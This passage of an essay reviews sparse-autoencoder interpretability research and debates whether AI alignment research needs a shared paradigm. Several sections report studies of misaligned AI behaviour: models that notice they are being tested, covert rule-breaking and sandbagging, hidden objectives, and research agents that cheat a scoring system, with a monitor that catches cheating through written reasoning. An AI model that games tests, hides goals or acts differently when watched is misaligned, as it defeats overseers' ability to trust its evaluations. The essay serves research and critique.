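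Researchers also measured how interpretable the latents were. People rated some by hand, but there were far too many to rate them all, so researchers automated the work. They gave a language model texts that strongly activated a latent and texts that did not, and asked what the first group had in common. They then tested whether a model given only this description could predict which other texts would activate the latent.

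The average of these scores can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an autoencoder with 15,000 latents that each detect one particular pair of words, and 1,000 uninterpretable latents that do nearly all the reconstruction. About 94 per cent of its latents would get a good score. The team recommends giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

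A more serious problem emerged in 2025, when Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet their latents scored about as well on automated ratings as those from trained models. A good score is therefore almost no evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned. Autoencoders might still find real concepts in trained models and patterns in the text itself in random ones, but the ratings don't distinguish between the two.

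Researchers had found latents easier to interpret than single neurons and the results of a few older ways of decomposing data. They had seldom compared latents with the ordinary tools for practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only three cases in which autoencoders had helped with such a task. Each case studied one example, and the quality of the comparisons varied. Autoencoder researchers mostly chose their own measures, whereas computer vision had ImageNet, a hard test that outsiders had set.

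### A hundred and thirteen probing tasks

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with five standard methods, the simplest being logistic regression. They also trained probes on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents whose values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

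*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether autoencoder probes help a researcher who already has the ordinary methods. For each task, the study picked the method that did best on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another set, because a researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best final score will sometimes win by luck. It did this with and without autoencoder probes among the candidates. When data was plentiful and the probes were included, the procedure picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy was slightly lower than without them.

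Autoencoders seemed more likely to help when data were poor, since a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half the examples. On average, the autoencoders did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. They also did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks in which the test examples differed from the training examples.

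One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. A latent that seemed to represent living rooms scored 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the text into French, the latent scored 0.64 and did not respond to the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" was accurate for the examples people had looked at.

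Anthropic had earlier reported that autoencoder probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they combined information from every word in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their tasks. In 19.6 per cent of the tasks, the autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes that used only the last word. That figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also combine information from every word, so much of the apparent advantage had come from limiting them to the last word.

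They also compared eight autoencoder designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a strong baseline, and that they had "really wanted SAEs to win". Researchers had spent over a year reducing reconstruction error, but their success barely improved the autoencoders' performance at probing, a task with possible practical uses.

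### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, tricks meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. Some of the new prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

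An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the original kind of prompt and above 0.999 on the new kind. No single latent separated even the training examples well. A probe on about 20 latents did, but it was clearly worse on the new prompts. The team had expected it to do better there, because a probe with few inputs should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Further training on conversations improved the autoencoders but closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one on the original activations, so the autoencoder was discarding some relevant information.

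The team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, though it did not call them useless. It based the decision on several results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both that study and the team's own research, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

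Other groups found similar results. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues that used 500 concepts. Four other methods detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder, including simply asking a language model whether the concept was present. To make a model write about a concept, asking it to and training it on examples both worked better than increasing a latent's activation.

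### What the defenders replied

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gave the strongest reply. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiments tested a claim about classifiers, that they generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder would produce better probes.

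If a good autoencoder would often lose such a contest, one loss is weak evidence that an autoencoder is poor. Nanda answered that he had changed his mind because several attempts at practical tasks had failed, not just one, the successes seemed contrived, and a really useful tool should not have been so hard to find uses for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good autoencoder would lose a given test 60 per cent of the time and a poor one 90 per cent. Each loss then multiplies the odds that autoencoders are poor by 1.5, and five independent losses multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

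The losses were not fully independent, because most of these tests used Gemma 2 models. If the autoencoders trained on those models were flawed, more tests with them would repeat the error, as Palmer's stain did across his biopsies. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this worry by repeating their main comparisons with a Llama model and a different set of autoencoders. Nanda's argument therefore seems good enough to justify a change of priorities, although it doesn't establish that better autoencoders would fail too.

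Peng and colleagues defend autoencoders on different grounds, pointing out that in all the failed tests, the researchers had named the concept in advance. An autoencoder's latents cannot contain more information about a text than the activations they come from, so with enough labelled examples an ordinary probe should usually do at least as well. But researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already thought of, whereas an autoencoder produces a long list of candidates. They can search this list for concepts that predict something of interest, such as which news headlines people click on. Anthropic used a related tool to study how a model writes rhyming poetry, and found that the model had represented possible rhyme words before it began the line.

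This distinction fits the results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and one of those colleagues, Rajiv Movva, had led the work on headlines. The distinction also needs its own tests, which should compare sparse autoencoders with other methods of discovery. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. Unlike ratings of latents, this test had a known answer. Sparse autoencoders helped, but an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

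Finding faults in data was the use of sparse autoencoders that held up best. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which presumably improved the linear probe that then beat their autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for full stops could distinguish AI-written text from human-written text, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. They could also find this fault with logistic regression, but they found it first with the autoencoder.

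Marks thinks a more valuable use is removing a concept from a classifier when nobody has labelled examples of it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. He accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but he does not accept that deleting words would work for subtler concepts. He also says he had always thought of autoencoders as "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's mechanisms. People who had hoped autoencoders would provide a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had more reason than he did to change their minds.

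### A paradigm from neuroscience

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, although its researchers often call it preparadigmatic. Both of those fields assume that networks represent things, and that many neurons can share in one representation. Interpretability researchers look for the text that most activates a neuron or latent, just as neuroscientists look for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most. They also switch off parts of a model to see what stops working, the way neuroscientists cool or damage brain tissue.

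Sharkey divides the history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that neural networks contain structure people can interpret, until polysemantic neurons caused a crisis. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition and soon adopted sparse autoencoders, which Sharkey had helped introduce. He thinks problems then accumulated until the results from Google DeepMind brought this wave to a crisis in 2025.

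Sparse autoencoders face anomalies beyond their losses to other methods. Researchers lack a satisfactory definition of a feature. When they train a larger autoencoder, a feature may split into several narrower ones, so no size gives the "true" list of features. A general latent may also fail to activate where a more specific one does. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because another latent already covers that word. Some features don't fit a single direction, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in one model's representations. These problems are evidence against a definitive list of features, even if autoencoders turn out to be useful for other things.

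The neuroscientist Adam Shai agreed with much of this but doubted that computational neuroscience has the right framework for explaining brains or models. He pointed out that the inherited approach has not made much progress on language models, even though they are intelligent systems that are easy to experiment on. He suspected that people who call the field preparadigmatic really mean that it has no useful paradigm yet. Another reader with a background in neuroscience thought some of the parallels were superficial, because almost every science increases or decreases variables to see what happens.

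Others would say instead that the field lacks good paradigms. On this view, a paradigm should have strong evidence behind it, apply to many cases and give later researchers something to build on. The mathematical description of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, meets all three conditions, but it is too low-level, as chemistry is for working out what an animal is trying to do. The idea that features are directions is closer to what researchers need, but it makes few firm predictions, so researchers who look for a direction and don't find one can always blame the data.

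Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers solvable puzzles, which Kuhn thought competing schools lack, so "preparadigmatic" does not quite describe their work. But these researchers shared a method and materials without an agreed theory of what a feature is, so they could not say what a correct decomposition would look like. Sharkey admitted he was not sure that anyone should act differently depending on whether the field has a paradigm.

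### Taking apart the weights

Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which his team has helped develop. It breaks down a model's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder breaks down its activations. The goal is to write the full list of weights as a sum of components, each of which carries out one mechanism. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the model's output on a text where that fact is irrelevant. The components must add up exactly to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible for any one text, and each should be simple.

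This would define a "feature" as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Requiring the components to sum to the model's weights should also limit splitting, because nobody can add components indefinitely without changing the total. It also means the result can't leave out any part of the model. Shai objected that the proposal sounded much like the second wave with weights in place of activations. He rewrote one of Sharkey's paragraphs as an argument for "activation decomposition" to show how little had to change. Another reader pointed out that researchers might explain many small components and be left with a large one they can't explain.

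Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that it would naturally resemble the work whose problems it was meant to solve. He acknowledged that the methods of mid-2025 were not yet robust or scalable enough to show that they solve those problems in practice. His argument gives a few researchers reason to develop the idea, but the evidence does not yet favour it over its rivals.

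### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued more broadly, in the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that researchers should spend less effort trying to understand networks completely. They recommended choosing tasks that stand in for real safety problems, trying the simplest method that might work, and judging progress by the results. By this standard, a linear probe that catches harmful requests is a success even if no one can explain the direction it uses.

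Critics replied that this approach judges work by two conflicting standards: whether it improves a safety measure and whether it explains how the model works. A method can do the first without the second, and a discovery about the model may not improve any measure for years. Studying a model's internals also takes more resources than changing its prompt. If the measure decides which projects continue, work that produces understanding will tend to be dropped, even if nobody intends that.

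This is a fair warning about a whole field, but the history of sparse autoencoders suggests that research on understanding also needs some outside check. Reconstruction error and automated ratings were measures too, and researchers used them to judge which projects looked promising, though they didn't show whether anyone understood more. A researcher who wants understanding for its own sake could still test whether an explanation predicts something that would be surprising if the explanation were wrong, and this test doesn't have to be a competition on a safety task.

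The same problem affects newer methods that train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences or to answer questions about them. Their output is much easier to read than a list of latents. But one team developing such a method warns that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model might report structure that isn't there. If the describing model says that the other model suspects it is being tested, it may be reading this from the activations or guessing it from the context.

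Barez and colleagues examine the related hypothesis that a model has access to facts about its own workings that outsiders cannot reliably infer from its behaviour. They conclude that such access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. A fluent description can therefore be as misleading as a high interpretability score, unless researchers test it where they already know what the model contains.

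### Where the tool fits in 2026

In their review, Barez and colleagues describe six orientations in mechanistic interpretability. Some researchers are pragmatic, while others still aim for a complete understanding. The rest study how models change as they learn, trace behaviour to its causes in training, ask models to interpret themselves, or automate the research. The field is therefore less united on a method than it looked in 2024.

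Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues call them a standard tool for extracting features and recommend them for exploring what a model represents. They consider linear probes and other supervised methods more direct for a concept the researcher can already name. This is close to the division Peng and colleagues proposed. After lowering the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's researchers released a second set of them, for the Gemma 3 models.

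Some technical problems remain. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the latents may almost never activate. A shared benchmark, SAEBench, now scores autoencoders on practical tasks as well as on reconstruction, but the ranking of designs changes with the measure. According to Barez and colleagues, designs that reconstruct activations more accurately do not reliably do better on the practical tasks.

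## How alignment research differs from these fields

People who worked on sparse autoencoders agreed that they were studying the inside of a trained network, but alignment researchers as a whole don't share an object of study. They also disagree about whether to try to converge on a paradigm, and some doubt that the histories of genetics or geology can guide a field whose goal is to make machines safe.

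### What alignment researchers want to agree on

People who want a paradigm for alignment usually start from Kuhn's account of immature fields. They argue that without shared concepts, researchers have to explain a whole way of thinking before anyone can judge their results. They accept this as a temporary burden, because the explanations spread ideas, and those that catch on may eventually form a paradigm. One researcher who considers alignment preparadigmatic expects researchers to discard more than 80 per cent of the field's current work at some point.

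Explanation did little to unite the fields that converged. Geneticists joined Morgan largely because they could use his maps, and computer vision researchers switched to neural networks after AlexNet won a contest they had entered themselves. Another alignment researcher similarly reads Kuhn as saying that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems its rivals also consider urgent. Researchers should therefore find out what each of the main camps considers urgent and work on those problems with their own methods. This is good advice if the camps consider many of the same problems urgent, but in alignment the overlap may be small. Someone who mainly fears systems far more capable than today's may not count any success with a present-day chatbot as progress.

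Others argue that a single paradigm would do harm. Researchers could build one around an idea such as agency (what it is for a system to pursue goals), hoping that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. But sciences have often needed several paradigms, and decades or centuries, to reach the questions that later researchers thought fundamental. Researchers could instead define the problem by settling which kind of AI they mean and what counts as good behaviour. That would give them something definite to work on, but nobody yet knows which definition is right. These critics instead propose that some researchers define the terms, others work out what the definitions imply, and others look for solutions under stated definitions, with several sets of definitions in use at once.

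Critics replied that hardly anyone had argued in print for the single paradigm this view opposes, and that a scheme for organizing all alignment research is itself a modest paradigm. Both points are fair, but the warning about definitions still matters. Morgan left development out of genetics with little harm to his work on transmission, but symbolic AI researchers set aside learning, which turned out to be what they needed most. Neither Morgan nor the AI researchers could have known in advance how much harm their definitions would do.

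Some researchers doubt that ordinary research will produce agreement. When two scientific theories predict different results, someone can usually do an experiment to test them, but approaches to alignment often differ only about systems that nobody has built. On this view, researchers should work on their disagreements directly. They could write down what each approach assumes, invite others to attack the assumptions, and hold meetings to find out exactly where two people disagree. It would be enough to agree on statements such as "if this project succeeds, it will have helped to make advanced AI safe", even if they still disagreed about which approach is best.

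Alignment researchers risk arguing for as long as Watson expected the introspectionists to. One proposal that might help is to check which results from several years ago researchers now regard as progress, and whether people recognized them as progress at the time. If people mostly did not, agreement in the field today would deserve little trust.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants researchers to agree on standards of evidence. Navaie fears that the high stakes and the difficulty of comparing rival frameworks reward premature consensus. Under the eight principles Navaie proposes, researchers would, among other things, register their plans in advance, publish their failures, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim. The requirements grow with the stakes, so an early conjecture needs little more than a clear label, while a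 claim used to justify releasing a model normally has to meet all eight principles. Navaie also adds the margin of safety in the worst case to Kuhn's five values.

In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and only one person classified them. This proposal is easy to combine with the other proposals, because people who disagree about what alignment is can still agree that outsiders should check results. But Navaie acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that papers that follow the code are right more often.

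### A safe machine instead of an explanation

Geneticists wanted to know how heredity works, whereas alignment researchers want to build a certain kind of machine. Some alignment researchers therefore think that engineering projects such as the Apollo programme are better models for their field than the sciences Kuhn studied. In their view, people in AI safety mostly agree about what they want and are unsure how to get it, while physicists with different paradigms may have different standards for what counts as an explanation.

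If alignment research is more like engineering than natural science, it has less need to converge on a theory. Engineers who design cars and engineers who design trains use the same physics without having to agree on one approach, and doctors agreed on how to treat ulcers before they knew how the infection caused them. But a mistaken design can do more damage than a mistaken theory, because alignment researchers' choices influence which AI systems get built, whereas geologists' beliefs had no effect on how the continents moved.

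*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) in effect disputes the premise that researchers agree on the goal. It describes three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argues that a realistic measure can advance alignment in one sense while setting it back in another. It traces these conflicts to different views of what could go wrong and different moral outlooks. As a hypothetical example, someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome training that makes a model obey its developers more reliably, while someone who fears what the developers will do with the model might consider that training dangerous.

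A related split divides AI safety researchers, who often study dangers from advanced systems, from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 stayed within one community. Co-authorship is a rough measure of agreement, since people may share a goal and never write a paper together. About half the researchers in the network had also touched on both subjects, within one paper or across several. Even so, researchers who want different things can't settle their dispute by building something and seeing whether it works. This favours converging later on a definition of alignment, although researchers could agree sooner on narrower requirements, such as that a model should not lie to its users.

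### Failures that nobody can try out

Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie argues that alignment researchers can't calculate a comparable figure, because they have no record of past catastrophes, no stable system to study and no complete list of ways the system could fail. They also can't deliberately cause the worst outcome to see what leads to it.

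Even for ordinary failures, clean tests show less than they seem to. If a model fails on one task in a thousand, the chance that a thousand randomly chosen tasks will reveal no failure is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A system that fails once in a thousand tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and that failure rate could be disastrous if the system handles millions of tasks. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when alignment researchers are worried about situations that have never arisen.

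This difference is a reason to converge later on any claim that a method will keep very capable systems safe. But it sets alignment apart less than it first appears to. Geologists couldn't experiment on continents, yet they agreed within a few years once they had measured magnetic stripes on the seafloor and earthquakes that one theory predicted and its rivals did not. Alignment researchers disagree about whether today's models can provide evidence of that kind. The most optimistic think that a method that aligns current models will also align more capable ones, so the field can learn from experiments like any other. The most pessimistic think that success on current models is no evidence about systems that can outwit their overseers.

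Experiments on current models can rule out some alignment approaches, even if they can't show that the remaining ones are safe. A method that fails on a weak model probably won't work on a stronger one that has more ways to evade it.

### Models that change within months

Phage researchers in 1952 were studying the same virus, T2, that others had studied in 1944. But AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so by the time anyone has checked a finding, few people may still use the model it describes.

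Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most research on the mechanisms inside networks examines a single model, often at a single point in its training. Results can change with the random seed used in training. Even sparse autoencoders can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study the training process, because an account of that process would apply to every model it produces. Before training a model, researchers can routinely predict how well it will predict text, but not yet whether it will be biased or unsafe.

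Some researchers compare the habit of patching finished models to behaviorism, which they say shaped behavior while refusing to theorize about what happens inside the mind. The comparison is reasonable, though behaviorist therapies show that a treatment can be useful without a theory. Anyone who relies on a patch has to keep checking it, because they don't know when it will stop working.

Rapid change in models is a reason to converge later on claims about how they work, but earlier on tests and procedures that anyone can repeat on the next model. The change may also be less disruptive than the number of new products suggests. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, who followed several mechanisms through training and across models of different sizes and found that they stayed broadly the same. Researchers who study what most language models have in common, such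 as the transformer design, have a more stable subject than those who study the quirks of one release.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Geneticists can study a fruit fly's eye colour without changing it, but an AI model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became less common when interventions increased the models' awareness of being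 tested, and more common when interventions reduced it. OpenAI and Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

As an invented example, suppose a safe model passes a test 99 per cent of the time, while an unsafe model passes 20 per cent of the time if the test looks like real use and 95 per cent if it looks like a test. A pass then favours safety by about 5 to 1 (0.99/0.20) if the test looks like real use, but by only 1.04 to 1 (0.99/0.95) if it looks like a test. Running more tests that look like tests would add little, much as Palmer's later biopsies added little, because a model that recognizes one of them will probably recognize the rest.

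Navaie goes further and says that a pass may be evidence of deception. This is true only if deceptive models pass more often than safe ones, which might happen if safe models sometimes fail the test by accident. Usually, passing a test that the model can recognize as a test is just weak evidence of safety.

Models that recognise they are being tested may behave differently, so evaluation awareness is a reason to converge later on any method supported mainly by good behaviour in tests. Other fields have faced milder versions of this problem. For example, patients who know which drug they are taking may report different symptoms, so doctors run double-blind trials. Alignment researchers could likewise agree early on how to disguise tests and measure awareness. Measuring awareness is easier while models write down their suspicions that they are being tested, as o3 often did, but nobody knows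 how long they will keep doing so.

### A possible deadline

Many alignment researchers think they have to solve their problem before AI systems become much more capable than people, perhaps within a few years. Geologists had no such deadline for understanding continental drift. Some alignment researchers conclude that the field should concentrate on the best approach available, because it has no time to work through a series of paradigms, while others think it should pursue several approaches because it would have no time to recover from a wrong choice.

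Suppose a field divides its researchers equally between two approaches, which have a 25 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of working in time. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.40.

Moving everyone to the first approach would be better only if doubling its staff raised its chance of success from 25 per cent to more than 40 per cent. That is plausible for work that needs a large team or a lot of computing, but less so when the obstacle is a missing idea, as it was for multilayer networks in the 1960s. The argument for temporary diversity among ulcer researchers depended on their being able to converge later, but alignment researchers might reach their deadline before they converge.

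The deadline therefore doesn't clearly favour earlier or later convergence. Not everyone accepts that there is a deadline, and people who share LeCun's doubts about language models will see less reason to hurry. Others hope to automate research so that more of it gets done before the deadline. Anthropic argues that as AI systems begin to help build their successors, automation is becoming more important for alignment research to keep pace.

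### Ten failures and an automated search

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a test of this idea on ten known failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent it to a separate evaluator. After seeing the score, the agent tried again. Agents could read one another's results but not the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

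Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The evaluator scored training on each benchmark by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the untrained model scored 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, training closed 0.3 of the 0.6 gap, or half. The evaluator combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

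According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's performance on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Chen and colleagues used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for more tests. The chosen methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all comparisons that used Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. Petri was a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark because nobody had used it to choose these methods. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

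The agents themselves converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a technique already prominent in the literature. Variety declined slightly over the runs while scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that could submit only methods that a language model rated as novel. These agents' benchmark scores were at least as good, but in the Petri audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Agents that could see one another's results closed 23.3 per cent of the gap, compared with 17.1 per cent for those that could not. Each condition was a single run, so this is only weak evidence that sharing helped.

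### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

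But the humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents improved theirs over many rounds. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. Some of these ideas might have needed only a small change, such as shorter training, that would have been obvious after seeing the first result.

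The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Suppose all the methods were equally good and noise typically moved a score by 3 points. The best of 150 scores would then be about 8 points above its true value, while the best of four human ideas would be about 3 points above. The agents would appear to lead by about 5 points even though their methods were no better.

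Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while ideas from six human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. It also says that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed more than 60 per cent of the gap. The agents still did clearly better, but by much less than the difference between 85 and 20 per cent suggests.

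Agents in 30 further runs started from a human idea and did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Another possible explanation is that the results came mostly from repeated trial and scoring, so the starting point hardly mattered. Someone had also chosen the failures and benchmarks beforehand, which was arguably the most important guidance.

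### What the study could justify

The study gives researchers a good reason to share a method for failures they can already measure. They could agree on benchmarks, keep some of them hidden, and let agents search for training methods. The study gives them much less reason to agree on a theory of alignment, or to believe that the same procedure will work on failures that nobody knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues cite Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research may be dangerous on such problems because people may not notice its mistakes. An earlier version of the study on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, without the qualification "well-characterized".

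A stronger test would hide a whole failure from the agents, not just one benchmark for a failure they know about. Agents could work on nine failures, and an outside team could then check whether a tenth had become better or worse. The team could also train a model to have a hidden objective, as Marks and colleagues did, and see whether the agents' methods removed it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which developers would need to know before relying on them.

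The evidence about stronger models is also limited. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The experiment used Petri both to guide the search and to report the result, so it lacked the independent check that Petri had provided in the main study. Anthropic calls the winning data, about 2,400 examples, roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training, but this comparison is weak because the normal training has to address more than these ten failures. A better experiment would use a much weaker model to align a much stronger one, and judge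 the result with audits not used in the search.

Independent replication would be fairly easy for the small models, because the code is public and each method trains in half an hour. A second group should choose its own benchmarks and use a different model to look for cheating, because Chen and colleagues' monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, and may have shared their blind spots. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because attempts to cheat still tend to appear in the model's written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

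Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on a different problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This makes the newer result more believable, but it isn't an independent replication, since Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both studies.
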